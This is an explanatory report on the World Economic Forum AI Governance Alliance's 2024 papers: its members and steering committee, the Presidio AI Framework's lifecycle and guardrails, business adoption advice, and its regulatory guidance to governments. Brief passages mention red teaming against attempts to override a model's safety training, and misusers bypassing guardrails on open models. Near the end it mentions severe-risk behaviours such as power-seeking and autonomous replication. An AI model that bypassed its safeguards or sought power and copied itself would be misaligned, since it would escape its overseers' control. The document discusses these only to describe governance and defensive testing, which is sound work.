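# The World Economic Forum AI Governance Alliance's reports on governing generative AI

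## The Alliance, its working groups and its reports

The World Economic Forum assembled the AI Governance Alliance in June 2023 to write guidance on generative AI, which is AI that produces new text, images, code or other content after training on large amounts of data. Its members are companies, governments, universities and civil society organisations. The Alliance's core guidance consists of three briefing papers from January 2024 and a longer report for governments from October 2024, the Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (the 360° report). The Forum has since renamed the group the AI Global Alliance.

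The World Economic Forum is an international non-profit organisation based near Geneva whose annual meeting at Davos draws political leaders, company executives and academics. It has no power to make or enforce rules, so it exerts influence by bringing these people together and publishing reports with them.

### From a summit to an alliance

From 26 to 28 April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Forum held a meeting on generative AI at its centre in the Presidio in San Francisco, with AI Commons, a small non-profit, as its partner. The four co-chairs came from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, IBM, LinkedIn and AI Commons, according to the World Economic Forum's *Breaking Down Barriers* (2023). More than 100 people took part, including company scientists, ethics leads, investors, officials and academics.

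The World Economic Forum's *Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023) contains 30 recommendations. Sixteen concern the development and release of models, five concern open innovation and international collaboration, and nine concern social progress. Most are a short paragraph long and address a very broad audience, such as "all stakeholders" or "policy-makers", but a few are more specific. Under recommendation 13, AI models would undergo a step-by-step review before and after release, patterned on clinical trials and run by an independent auditor or international agency, perhaps with a licensing system. Recommendation 21 is that policy-makers consider creating a global AI governance initiative, which would gather experts from many fields, widen access to infrastructure and help countries harmonise their responses.

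The Forum published the Presidio Recommendations on 14 June 2023 and launched the Alliance the next day. Cathy Li, who ran the Forum's AI work at the time, described the Alliance as "born from the Presidio Recommendations" in *AI Governance Alliance unveils inaugural report on equitable AI strategies*. However, the Alliance only loosely fits recommendation 21, which assigned its task to policy-makers. The Forum, a private organisation, convenes the Alliance as a membership group that includes both governments and the companies they might regulate.

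This mixture was deliberate, and the Forum calls it "multistakeholder", its usual word for work that involves companies, governments, academics and civil society groups together. In *We must come together to ensure an AI future*, Jeremy Jurgens, a managing director of the Forum, acknowledged that the United Nations, the OECD, the G7 and individual countries had already put forward principles and proposals. Jurgens thought these were promising but insufficient, because the technology was moving too fast and spreading too widely for anything short of global public-private collaboration. The launch announcement (World Economic Forum, 2023) included supporting statements from Brad Smith of Microsoft, Kent Walker of Google, Nick Clegg of Meta and Gary Cohn of IBM, who all later joined the Alliance's steering committee.

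### Three working groups, three papers

The Alliance divided its work among three groups from the start, and each produced one of the January 2024 papers.

The safe systems and technologies group worked on guardrails for foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt to many specific tasks. The Alliance uses "guardrail" for any technical tool or human procedure meant to reduce a risk from a model, such as a watermark or a documentation template, whereas in everyday AI engineering the word often means a filter on a model's inputs or outputs. The group's paper is the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), which is a separate document from the Presidio Recommendations.

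The responsible applications and transformation group looked at how organisations that adopt generative AI should choose and manage their uses of it. Its paper, *Unlocking Value from Generative AI*, is the second of three collected in the World Economic Forum's *AI Governance Alliance Briefing Paper Series* (2024).

The resilient governance and regulation group covered national rules and international cooperation. It focused largely on interoperability, the degree to which rules or standards in different countries are compatible, so that meeting one helps to meet another. This matters a great deal to a company that sells the same model in forty countries, and to a small country that would rather not write its own standards from scratch. The group's paper is the World Economic Forum's *Generative AI Governance* (2024).

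Each group worked with a "knowledge partner", a company that supplies staff to help write a Forum report. The reading guide to the series lists an audience for each paper. The last two columns of the table show the number of names in the papers' lists of contributors.

| Working group | Paper | Intended reader | Knowledge partner | Partner staff credited | Group members thanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
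| Safe systems and technologies | *Presidio AI Framework* | Developers, adopters and policy-makers with a technical interest | IBM Consulting | 7 | about 60 |
| Responsible applications and transformation | *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* | Decision-makers in corporate strategy | IBM Consulting | 8 | about 90 |
| Resilient governance and regulation | *Generative AI Governance* | Business leaders and policy-makers concerned with law and policy | Accenture | 6 | about 85 |

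Above the groups sat a steering committee, which gave general direction. The World Economic Forum lists seventeen members in the series. Eleven came from companies:

- Nick Clegg (Meta)
- Gary Cohn (IBM)
- Orit Gadiesh (Bain & Company)
- Daphne Koller (Insitro)
- Anna Makanju (OpenAI)
- Durga Malladi (Qualcomm)
- Andrew Ng (DeepLearning.AI)
- Sabastian Niles (Salesforce)
- Brad Smith (Microsoft)
- Mustafa Suleyman (then at Inflection AI)
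- Kent Walker (Google)

Three were ministers: Paula Ingabire of Rwanda, Omar Sultan Al Olama of the United Arab Emirates and Josephine Teo of Singapore. The other three were academics: Sadie Creese of Oxford, Xue Lan of Tsinghua and Lynne Parker of Tennessee. Nobody on the committee came from a civil society group or a trade union. The Forum's earlier Global AI Action Alliance had a broader steering committee, which included the head of the International Trade Union Confederation as well as IBM's chief executive, according to VentureBeat's *World Economic Forum launches global alliance to speed adoption of trustworthy AI*.

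### Who wrote the papers

Each paper's list of contributors starts with a handful of Forum staff and the "project fellows", all of whom worked for the knowledge partner, which was IBM for the first two papers and Accenture for the third. A much longer list of working group members follows, whom the Forum thanks for "critical input and feedback to the drafts". The lists show fairly clearly that the Forum and a consulting firm wrote the drafts and the members commented on them. The drafters also drew on interviews and workshops. None of the three papers records any member's dissent or which comments the drafters accepted.

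A wide range of people commented on the papers. Those who commented on the *Presidio AI Framework* included staff of Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon Web Services, Cohere, Huawei and Tencent, and academics from MIT, Berkeley, Toronto and Singapore. They also included Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology. Emilia Javorsky, also of the Institute, commented on the business paper.

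The group behind the business paper consisted largely of executives from companies that sell or use AI. Some had a direct interest in its contents, since five of its six case studies of generative AI in use feature a company with someone in the working group or on the drafting team: Brex, IKEA, Google, IBM, and Synthesia with PepsiCo. The sixth, on the drug discovery company Insilico Medicine, has no such link. The case studies are therefore closer to members' accounts of their own projects than to an independent sample.

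The World Economic Forum credits more public officials for the third paper than for the others. They came from twelve national governments, including those of Germany, Japan, Brazil, Malaysia and Estonia. The Forum also credits an aide to a member of the European Parliament, the AI critic Gary Marcus, and people from INTERPOL, UNICEF and several advocacy groups, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Dan Hendrycks took part as executive director of the Center for AI Safety, which issued a public statement in 2023 on the risk of human extinction from AI.

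No official of the United States, Chinese or British government appears among the commenters on the third paper, although the United States and China are home to most of the leading developers. The three working group lists include no one from OpenAI or Anthropic, and only OpenAI of the two had a seat on the steering committee.

### What the disclaimer allows

The papers list contributors from the AI industry, a dozen governments and safety organisations, but the Forum does not present the findings as their agreed position. A disclaimer at the front of each paper describes the findings as the result of a collaborative process that the Forum "facilitated and endorsed", and adds that they do not necessarily represent the views of the Forum, or of all its members, partners and other stakeholders. On a strict reading, the Forum endorses only the process. A second notice, above the contributors'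 names, extends the same caution to every person and organisation listed.

The third paper shows why the caution is needed. It sets out the debate over whether policy should concentrate on existential risk or on present harms, citing the Center for AI Safety's statement for one side and its opponents for the other. Hendrycks could hardly have endorsed both positions, and the paper does not suggest that he did.

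The Forum is less careful in the same volume's reading guide to the series, which refers to "the consensus and knowledge that emanate from each working group" and gives the safe systems group the task of "establishing consensus" on safeguards. Those pages alone would mislead a reader. The disclaimer is more specific and should prevail. A fair citation of the *Presidio AI Framework* would attribute it to Forum and IBM staff who consulted about 60 specialists. A government that wanted to know whether Google or Huawei accepted a particular guardrail would have to ask the company.

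### The launch at Davos

In November 2023 the Forum brought the Alliance back to San Francisco for a summit of more than 200 people, who called for a robust international framework for AI governance, according to the World Economic Forum's *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023). Li says the summit helped lay the groundwork for the papers, which came out on 18 January 2024, during the Forum's annual meeting at Davos.

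The Forum headlined its announcement *AI Governance Alliance Calls for Inclusive Access to Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and warned that the technology could widen the existing digital divide and leave billions of people in developing countries behind (World Economic Forum, 2024). It called for better data across nations, more access to computing power, foundation models adapted to local needs, and education to build local expertise, all supported by new institutions and public-private partnerships. Ministers from the United Arab Emirates and Rwanda backed the appeal, and Ingabire announced plans for a summit on AI in Africa towards the end of that year.

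The announcement's headline emphasized access for poorer countries, but this is a main theme of only the third paper. The first two deal with building models safely and adopting them in business. The announcement included no sums of money, deadlines or named funder for computing power or data, so the Alliance was asking others to act on access.

### A new name and a larger membership

The World Economic Forum could have changed the AI Governance Alliance's name to the AI Global Alliance at any time between October 2024, when it published the 360° report under the old name, and June 2026, where the timeline in *About the AI Global Alliance* now ends. The timeline doesn't show when the name changed because it applies the new name retrospectively, listing the "Launch of the AI Global Alliance" under June 2023. The two are clearly the same body, since the old web address now opens a page with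 the new name and the same history.

The Alliance has changed its structure as well as its name. It began with the support of the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution and is now part of its Centre for AI Excellence. It now has seven workstreams instead of three working groups, according to the World Economic Forum's *AI Global Alliance*. One is still called resilient governance and regulation, and another, on frontier AI systems, continues the technical work on guardrails. The other five cover the transformation of industries, regional competitiveness, "AI-first" enterprises, energy, and a recognition programme for successful business uses of AI. Adoption and competitiveness now take up more of the programme than governance does.

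Membership has grown several times over since January 2024, when the Alliance had more than 250 members from over 200 organisations. The Alliance's home page now lists more than 1,200 individual members and more than 600 organisations, while its "About" page still lists 603 members from more than 500. The lower figure is probably out of date, because Digital Watch's *World Economic Forum*, an undated profile that uses the old name, gives a similar count of over 600 members from more than 460 organisations.

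## What the Alliance advised companies that build or adopt models

The *Presidio AI Framework*, the more technical of the Alliance's two papers for companies, starts from the problem that control over a model is often divided between companies. A company that adapts somebody else's model usually had no say in its design, and the designer may never learn what the adapter did with it.

### Six phases and four actors

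The World Economic Forum divides a model's life into six phases and distinguishes four main actors:

- The model creator designs, trains and releases the model.
- The model adapter tailors the model to a particular task before it goes into an application.
- The model user works with the model directly, through an interface that the creator provides.
- The application user reaches the model only indirectly, usually through a product built on an adapted version.

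Creators and adapters may also employ validators to test a model, or bring in outside auditors to certify it.

The cycle starts with data management. The creator identifies the types of data that will go into the model, such as web pages, copyrighted works, private records or material that people have agreed to share, because each type carries its own legal risks. In the building phase, the creator trains and fine-tunes the model, checks its performance and audits it before approving it. In the release phase, the creator decides how much access to give outsiders.

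Once a model is released, people can either use it directly or adapt it. In the use phase, they type requests into the creator's own interface, so they depend on safeguards the creator has already put in place. In the adaptation phase, an adapter assesses the risks of its intended use, selects a model and chooses a technique, such as writing better prompts, adding retrieval (giving the model relevant documents to draw on when it answers) or fine-tuning (training the model further on examples of the task). The adapter then integrates the model by connecting it to an application.

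The Forum says the framework extends to a model's "eventual retirement", but none of its six phases covers retirement. An adapter that has built a product on a model would want to know what happens when the creator stops supporting the model.

### How much access to give

The release phase has five options, which the Forum calls a gradient of access. The table summarizes the Forum's account of each option's safety benefits and drawbacks.

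| Release type | Safety gain | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | The creator controls all use, can protect private data and is clearly responsible | Outsiders can see little of the design and can hardly audit it |
| Hosted (through the creator's interface) | The creator can block sensitive requests, track use and improve responses | Outsiders still have little insight into the model |
| API (a connection for other software) | Outsiders can adapt and study the model and report weaknesses, while the creator keeps control | Transparency is still limited, yet attackers may be able to infer details of the model |
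| Downloadable | Adapters can inspect and modify the components that the creator releases | Misusers can bypass guardrails, and the creator struggles to track use |
| Fully open | Anyone can audit the model and help to improve its safety | Misuse is more likely, and it is unclear who is accountable |

The Forum recommends none of the five options and leaves the choice to the creator. It warns that misuse may become more likely as models become more open, unless oversight improves to match. The table also shows that many more people can use a hosted model than a fully closed one, but they can examine it hardly any better, so hosting is not much of a compromise between closed and open.

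The Forum took the gradient from Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) but left out one of its six levels of access, gradual or staged release, in which a creator starts with a small group and widens access over time. This omission is unfortunate in a paper about catching problems early, because a limited release lets a creator change course before thousands of people have downloaded a model that cannot be recalled.

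### The six highlighted guardrails

The World Economic Forum highlights two guardrails each for building, release and adaptation.

The first guardrail for building models is red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find how it fails. The Forum wants creators to do this early, during fine-tuning and validation. The tests should cover attempts to override the model's instructions or safety training, leaks, false statements, toxic content, and the reproduction of personal information or other people's intellectual property. The Forum concedes that red teaming works on known weaknesses but may miss unknown ones, especially before a mass release.

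The other building guardrail is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the creator trains the main model to produce answers that score well. This can introduce new biases, and the data involved raises privacy and security questions. Creators can automate much of the work by having one language model attack another or supply the ratings. This saves a lot of time, but the Forum cautions that it may introduce vulnerabilities that nobody has fully identified.

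At release, the creator should restrict the model's use and document how it was built and what its limits are, so that adapters have this information. The Forum suggests separate templates for different readers, such as business owners and auditors, and wants someone responsible for collecting the facts at every phase. It acknowledges that creators may struggle to decide which facts are useful and how much proprietary information to disclose. Creators can restrict use through user tracking, filters that block harmful requests, and licences that forbid certain purposes. The Forum lists the need for standard licences and high-quality filtering tools as a limitation of these measures.

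For companies that adapt models, the Forum highlights drift monitoring and watermarking. An adapter monitors drift by regularly comparing a model's performance after launch with the performance it expected, since changing data or hostile inputs can make the output worse. This is the only one of the six measures for which the Forum mentions no limitation, though it obviously can't detect a problem until after it has begun. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that software can detect, which helps identify AI-generated content. People can remove watermarks, or paraphrase a text until the pattern disappears.

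### Moving safeguards earlier

"Shift-left" is a software engineering term for moving tests and safeguards to an earlier stage, on the picture of a project that runs from left to right. The World Economic Forum applies it to foundation models in three ways:

- From release to building: the creator adds safeguards while building the model, and records facts about the model and its data along the way.
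- From adaptation or use to release: the creator adds further safeguards, sets rules for use and writes full documentation, so that others can make informed decisions.
- From application to adaptation: the adapter adds safeguards that suit the task before the model reaches a product, and documents them for the people who will use it.

The Forum's best example is a request to delete personal data. Some countries give people the right to have their information removed from a model. A trained model does not store a person's details in a separate record that an engineer can erase, so the creator may need to retrain it, at great expense. Adapters also have no easy way to stop the information from appearing in the output. Removing personal data before training would be much cheaper, but the Forum does not include this among its six guardrails.

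The Forum asks companies to weigh a safeguard's effectiveness at each phase against its cost and its effect on the model's creativity, since adding a safeguard earlier is not always better. A filter that suits a homework tutor for children would hinder a crime novelist, so the adapter should add it.

### An invented example

Suppose a bank downloads a model to draft letters to customers about overdue loans.

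The creator gathers web pages as training data and notes their sources. One source is a debt advice site where people have posted their names and addresses. During development, the creator's red team should check whether the model repeats such details. The creator then releases the model with a document explaining that the model was tested only in English, and a licence that forbids using it to decide who gets credit.

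The bank is the adapter. Its staff read the documentation, assess the risks and fine-tune the model on old letters. They add retrieval so that each draft draws on the customer's current balance. Validators compare several hundred drafts with the accounts and record the error rate. The bank then integrates the model with its letter system, where employees, who are the application users, must approve each draft. The use phase doesn't apply because nobody at the bank uses the model through the creator's own interface.

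Suppose the creator skipped the test for personal information, and the bank sends a letter with a stranger's address in it. The creator can fix the next version but not the copy on the bank's servers. The bank has to either filter its drafts, which will miss some cases, or switch to a new model and repeat the fine-tuning and checks. If the creator had also left out the note about English, the bank might learn of that gap from complaints about garbled letters in Spanish. If the bank began to monitor errors only after those complaints, it would have no figure from the launch for comparison.

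The customers who receive the letters are not among the framework's four actors, because they use neither the model nor the application. But they suffer the harm and are the people most likely to notice a wrong balance.

### How far the framework goes

The framework would help the bank check that somebody is responsible for each phase, but not judge whether that person has done enough. It contains no thresholds, measures or order of priority, so a creator could claim to have followed it after either two days or two months of red teaming. The World Economic Forum also gives no data on how often any guardrail prevents harm, or on how much money an early safeguard saves. These gaps are serious because the Forum says it wrote the framework partly in response to uncertainty about how effective guardrails are.

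The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much more specific about red teaming. Independent experts wrote the code, which came out on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. They include IBM, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

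The code's rules on testing are in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy of the official text. They apply only to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. Red teaming is one of several testing methods that these companies can use. They commit to:

- match the skill of the attackers they are worried about, and try to break their own safeguards
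- give testers enough time, with at least 20 business days as the guide for most risks, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless they can find none or the model is no riskier than one already assessed
- define measurable levels of risk in advance, and proceed only if they determine that the risk is acceptable.

The code also addresses the weakness in red teaming that the Forum concedes. Developers must include open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, and generally have to keep giving outside evaluators access after release. Each company still sets its own risk levels and decides what is acceptable, but it must justify its decision to the EU's AI Office.

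The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Forum, because the code came eighteen months later and its writers had a law to work from and a small group of developers to address. The code would also do less for a company like the invented bank. Developers that sign it agree to answer questions from companies that build on their models, normally within 14 days, but many free and open-source models are exempt, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. MLex's *EU’s code for AI models insufficient for downstream compliance, experts warn* reports that experts consider the code's transparency measures insufficient for companies that must meet the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses.

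The Forum described the framework's coverage as "by no means exhaustive". It kept to two guardrails per phase for brevity and promised a longer list and a checklist for putting the framework into practice. These caveats reasonably explain why some guardrails are missing. They explain the lack of measures less well, since a sentence on what to measure for each of the six guardrails would have taken up very little space.

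### Choosing where to use generative AI

The World Economic Forum's *Unlocking Value from Generative AI* (2024) covers the earlier decision of whether generative AI suits a given task. It reports that companies tend to start with small, simple uses, involve their staff in finding them, and expand the pilots that prove valuable. Each proposed use also goes through three "evaluation gates", in any order.

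At the business impact gate, a company considers whether a use fits its strategy and how it would affect revenue, costs and staff. The Forum divides uses into those that make people more productive, those that let people do things they lacked the skills for, such as writing code, and those that solve problems nobody could solve before. The bank's letters would be in the first group.

At the operational readiness gate, the company checks that it has accurate and secure data, skilled staff and enough computing power. It also needs ways to collect user feedback and to trace an output back to the model and data used to produce it.

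The investment strategy gate covers the choice between an open model, one from a supplier and one built in-house. The company considers how soon the use will pay off, whether other departments could reuse the work, and what it will cost to train staff and comply with regulation.

These are sensible questions, but the Forum does not say which answers should lead a company to drop an idea. In the Forum's summary, companies weigh the effects on jobs, energy use and the risk of false output after they have selected a use. This order fits poorly with the advice in the *Presidio AI Framework* to deal with risks as early as possible. Some safeguards come up at the readiness gate, but a company could follow the sequence and not ask who will lose work until it has already committed itself.

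Four functions within the company then share the job of introducing the technology:

- Governance brings together legal, IT, security, personnel and sustainability staff. The Forum considers an AI ethics council "indispensable for any organization", and suggests that smaller ones could use an external council.
- Communication teams explain to staff and the public what the technology can do and where it fails.
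- Operations teams put the chosen uses into practice and spread them across the company.
- Change management covers retraining and new career paths. Personnel staff should take part from the beginning, so that they can assess the effect on jobs.

The Alliance makes the practical point that even a company with no generative AI of its own needs a workplace policy, because employees are probably already using the technology on their own devices. The Forum also asserts that how well the four functions work together "correlates directly" with how responsibly a company expands its use of AI, but offers no data to support this.

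### Where the success stories come from

The Forum illustrates the benefits of generative AI with six case studies. Six of the seven sources it cites for them are the companies' own pages, and the seventh is a Nature Research Media article about Insilico Medicine. Two of the most striking figures show the problem with relying on such sources.

Brex, which provides company credit cards, has an AI assistant that fills in expense reports. According to the World Economic Forum, the assistant fully handles 51% of card swipes and has generated more than 1.4 million receipts. The Forum cites the press release in which Brex (2023) launched the assistant, but the 51% figure does not appear in it. The release does mention the 1.4 million receipts, but Brex credits them to its AI capabilities in general, and the assistant only launched that day. Brex may well have supplied the 51% figure directly, since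 its chief strategy officer was in the working group, but readers can't check it or find out what "fully handles" means.

Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find a drug candidate for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The Forum reports that this took less than 18 months and cost a tenth as much as a conventional programme. It cites Insilico's post *First Generative AI Drug Begins Phase II Trials with Patients* (2023), which says "just 18 months" and "a fraction of the cost". The figure of a tenth appears in *Quicker Cures*, a blog post by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which compares Insilico's spending with the more than $400 million that traditional methods would have cost. VentureBeat makes clear that the $400 million is Insilico's own estimate.

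The drug has since done fairly well in a mid-stage trial. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres in lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.3, according to *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*. This is better evidence than anything in the Forum's case study, but it concerns whether the drug works, not how much time or money AI saved.

Another case comes from IBM, the paper's knowledge partner, which worked with NASA to build a model that analyses satellite images. The Forum says the model "is estimated" to make such work four times faster with half as much labelled data. It does not say who made the estimate, and it cites an IBM post whose title refers to a different model, for weather and climate.

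All six cases are successes. None describes a company rejecting an idea at one of the three gates or a safeguard catching an error, so they are evidence that some companies are pleased with generative AI, but not that the Forum's advice helped them.

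## What the Alliance advised governments

The Alliance addressed governments in two papers. *Generative AI Governance*, from January 2024, mostly describes the choices governments face and the arguments on each side. The 360° report, published on 8 October 2024, is closer to a procedure that starts with a country's existing laws.

### Four approaches to regulation

The World Economic Forum sorts the ways that governments regulate AI into four approaches, each with its own weaknesses.

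| Approach | What the government does | Example | One weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-based | Classifies AI systems by the harm they could cause | The EU's AI Act (provisional agreement, 2023) | It may keep new companies out of high-risk areas |
| Rules-based | Lays down detailed requirements | China's interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | Rigid rules can make compliance more expensive |
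| Principles-based | Sets general principles and leaves the details to organisations | Canada's voluntary code of conduct (2023) | Organisations may interpret the principles differently |
| Outcomes-based | Sets measurable goals without prescribing how to reach them | Japan's guidelines for implementing AI principles (2022) | It can be unclear who is accountable |

Countries can combine these approaches. A government might classify the risks it can predict and set required outcomes for those it can't. The categories are rather loose, since the example of an outcomes-based approach is a Japanese document with "principles" in its title. The Forum doesn't recommend one approach over the others, and it had little evidence for doing so, because three of its four examples dated from 2023 and the EU had not yet passed its Act.

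The World Economic Forum is firmer about the need for compatible rules. It wants national standards bodies to work with international programmes, and regulators to use flexible tools such as sandboxes, which let companies test AI in a controlled setting. It mentions European trade unions' objection that standards shift regulatory power from governments to private bodies, but does not answer it.

### Two debates left open

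One debate is whether policy should focus on long-term existential risk or on the harms AI already causes. The best argument for the long-term side, as the World Economic Forum presents it, is that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous systems. The other side argues that present harms are urgent and fall hardest on vulnerable people, and that speculative dangers divert money and regulators' attention from those harms.

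Some who put present harms first also claim that dealing with known harms will take care of the long-term risks. If that were true, a government could start with present harms and lose little. It is probably true of some measures, such as outside testing and incident reporting. But a law against biased hiring software would do nothing about a system that copies itself onto other computers.

The other debate is about open and closed models. Supporters of open models argue that wider access encourages competition and lets more people study a model's risks, including bias against marginalised groups. Supporters of closed models reply that a company can fix flaws in a model it controls, but flaws in an open model are hard to patch. Critics of closed models worry that a few companies will accumulate power and knowledge. The Forum treats openness as a spectrum, as it does in the *Presidio AI Framework*,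 but it does not suggest how capable or dangerous a model must be before a government should restrict its release.

### The case for including the Global South

The World Economic Forum reports that 114 of 193 countries had no national AI strategy, almost all of them in the Global South. It defines the Global South as sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, the South Pacific and parts of Central and South Asia. It also reports that China, the EU and North America accounted for 46% of AI policy and governance frameworks, compared with 5.7% for Latin America and 2.4% for Africa.

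The first figure comes from a 2023 index by the consultancy Oxford Insights, but the percentages come from a 2021 OECD database, so they were already old when the paper came out. The Forum concludes from them that governance frameworks come "predominantly" from China, the EU and North America. Yet 46% is less than half, and the three figures together leave a similar share unaccounted for. Even so, the gap between Africa and the richer regions is very wide.

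The Forum gives several reasons for including poorer countries in AI development and governance. Companies develop the major models mainly in the United States and China and train them on data from North America, Europe and China, so the models reflect those places. Poorer countries often lack the computing power, technical education and well-funded regulators to do much about this. Without a role, they could end up only as consumers of the technology or as a source of digital labour. Rules written without them may also be ineffective or harmful there.

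The January paper's remedy is "co-governance", which would go beyond consulting these countries, but the Forum does not say which decisions they would share in or through what body. The 360° report is a little more concrete, suggesting that countries share computing power and data, or even own them jointly. It also notes that an open model alone may not be enough, since the way a model divides text into units can make it hard to adapt to a new language.

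### Existing law first

The 360° report has three parts, called "Harness past", "Build present" and "Plan future". The first advises governments to examine their existing laws and regulators before creating new ones. It lists what generative AI complicates in privacy, copyright, consumer protection, product liability and competition law. In product liability, for example, it is hard to decide what counts as a defect, because a general-purpose model has no specific purpose until somebody uses it.

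The Forum advises governments to then clarify who is responsible for what along the supply chain. This is difficult because one company may play several roles and no company can see the whole chain. The Forum recommends general guidance that can be adapted to the facts of each case. Officials should consider how much control, influence and money each party has, and how well it can remedy harm. They should also require companies to make outputs traceable to their origins, with some protection for trade secrets and personal data.

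The Forum's criteria for dividing blame are more useful to a court or regulator than the *Presidio AI Framework*, which lists the actors but gives no method for dividing blame among them. But the Forum does not rank its criteria, so a small company with full control over a harmful product and a large one with little control could each argue that the other is to blame.

Finally, the government checks whether its regulators have the powers, expertise and staff to enforce the law.

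### A bank with two duties

The World Economic Forum illustrates conflicts between laws with the example of a bank that uses generative AI. Privacy law requires the bank to collect only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose, while anti-money-laundering rules require it to investigate its customers thoroughly, which means collecting more. The Forum covers this example in two sentences without offering a solution, but its procedure can partly address the conflict.

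Suppose a bank wants a model to read new customers' documents and flag suspicious ones. The government would first identify the bank's privacy and financial duties and the regulators that enforce them. One strategy in the report is to issue guidance on how far a purpose justifies collecting data in a particular sector, such as finance. The privacy and financial regulators could write this guidance together and list the documents that a check requires. In the United Kingdom, they could do this through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, to which both already belong.

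The next step is to assign responsibility. The bank decides what to collect, so it should answer for collecting too much. The model's creator should disclose known weaknesses, including any tendency to memorise and repeat personal details. The government could then consult banks and privacy groups, and let the bank test the system in a sandbox to see whether it catches as many suspicious customers with less data.

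The procedure does not settle which duty takes priority if the regulators disagree, or who decides. It also leaves open whether the bank may use its customers' passports to train the model, which is probably the harder problem. The EU's privacy law already permits a company to process data when another law obliges it to, so banks there have had both duties for years. But training a model is a new use of the same documents that the money-laundering rules don't require.

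### One agency or many regulators

A government that finds its regulators inadequate can strengthen them or create a central AI agency. The World Economic Forum advises considering existing regulators first, because they know their own sectors. It reports the argument that highly capable foundation models need a central agency. It also reports the counterarguments that a central agency may be more prone to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and may be less effective across AI's many uses than regulators with specialist knowledge.

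The main text attributes the case for a central agency to "some". Only an endnote identifies the source, an article by Brad Smith of Microsoft, who sat on the Alliance's steering committee. The Forum also writes that "many" would prefer a compromise, a council that coordinates and advises existing regulators, but it cites only one paper for this. A council would need less money than an agency with enforcement powers.

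The two arguments are partly about different things, since the one for a central agency concerns the most powerful models, while the one for existing regulators, based on their specialist knowledge, concerns uses of AI in places such as hospitals and banks. A government could therefore have a central body for models and leave uses to existing regulators. The EU had already chosen roughly this arrangement. Its AI Office supervises general-purpose models and national authorities oversee AI systems, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Forum mentions the AI Office mainly as an example of how to make good use of a small staff.

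### Involving companies, universities and civil society

In the second part of the 360° report, the World Economic Forum suggests that governments influence companies more through rewards than through orders. Governments could offer tax breaks and grants for responsible AI, prefer responsible suppliers when they buy AI, and give such companies access to public datasets. The toughest suggestion is that governments consider making companies spend a fixed share of their research budgets on responsible AI or training.

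Several of these rewards would go to companies with "demonstrable responsible AI metrics", but the Forum doesn't specify any such metrics. It recommends that governments promote existing frameworks, including its own *Presidio AI Framework*. That framework contains no measures, so a purchasing official could not use it to decide which of two bidders is more responsible.

Universities need computing power, data and research grants, because the cost of generative AI has moved much of the leading research into companies and left fewer independent people to check it. The Forum also wants governments to close the pay gap between universities and industry, but does not estimate the cost. Civil society groups need training, tools and money to assess the effects of AI independently. They should also be included in task forces and institutes from the start, since governments often bring them in late.

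All this consultation gives companies more chances to influence the rules. The World Economic Forum acknowledges the danger and suggests several safeguards:

- term limits for members of advisory boards
- compulsory disclosure of how far industry takes part in research collaborations
- balanced representation of the different sectors
- openness about how officials review the advice they receive, with stronger protection for whistleblowers.

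These proposals are sensible but thin. The Forum doesn't say how long the terms should be, and it proposes no rule to stop officials from moving straight into jobs at the companies they regulated. It also recommends "discretion" and legal safe harbours so that companies will share information about their models, which could easily conflict with openness. Most members of the Alliance's own steering committee came from companies, so the committee would have struggled to meet the standard of balance.

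In November 2026, members of the EU's advisory forum on the AI Act elected two co-chairs for two years, one to represent commercial views and one to represent non-commercial views, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

### Preparing for change

The third part of the report deals with governments' tendency to fall behind the technology. The World Economic Forum recommends training officials, particularly those who buy AI and need to test what a vendor offers. It also advises governments to watch for new capabilities, combinations of AI with other technologies, and changes in how people interact with it, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

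Foresight exercises help officials plan for several possible futures. Dubai scored its agencies on how well they used foresight and shared the rankings to make the agencies compete.

The most interesting proposal is for rules that are revised in light of their effects. A government would write the goals, measures of success and thresholds for change into the rule from the start. For example, it might require labels on AI-generated images and oblige the regulator to revise the requirement if surveys showed that most people did not notice the labels. The Forum gives no example of its own, so it is hard to tell how much it expects such rules to do. It warns that faster regulation should not weaken oversight or the separation of powers.

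The report ends with six areas for international cooperation: standards, safety, definitions of risk, prohibitions, shared knowledge and shared infrastructure. Countries would agree on how to describe and manage risks but decide for themselves which uses count as high-risk.

### Severe risks

The World Economic Forum acknowledges that larger models may develop dangerous abilities that smaller ones lack. It mentions "power-seeking behaviours", in which a system acquires resources and authority, as well as autonomous replication and long-term planning. It calls for suitable "governance benchmarks" for these abilities, but does not describe a test for any of them or say what a government should do if a model failed one. It is more specific about biological risks, suggesting restrictions on high-risk research, strict containment and worldwide tracking of high-security disease laboratories.

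The report also calls for treaties or other agreements to prohibit specific forms of AI research, development and use, because misuse anywhere could have severe global consequences. This is one of the report's strongest recommendations, but the Forum doesn't name any forms to prohibit.

In the same table, the Forum warns against putting long-term risks ahead of present harms. It does not also warn against neglecting long-term risks, although the January paper had presented that as a real objection. The report therefore leans, without explanation, towards one side of a debate that the Alliance had earlier left open.

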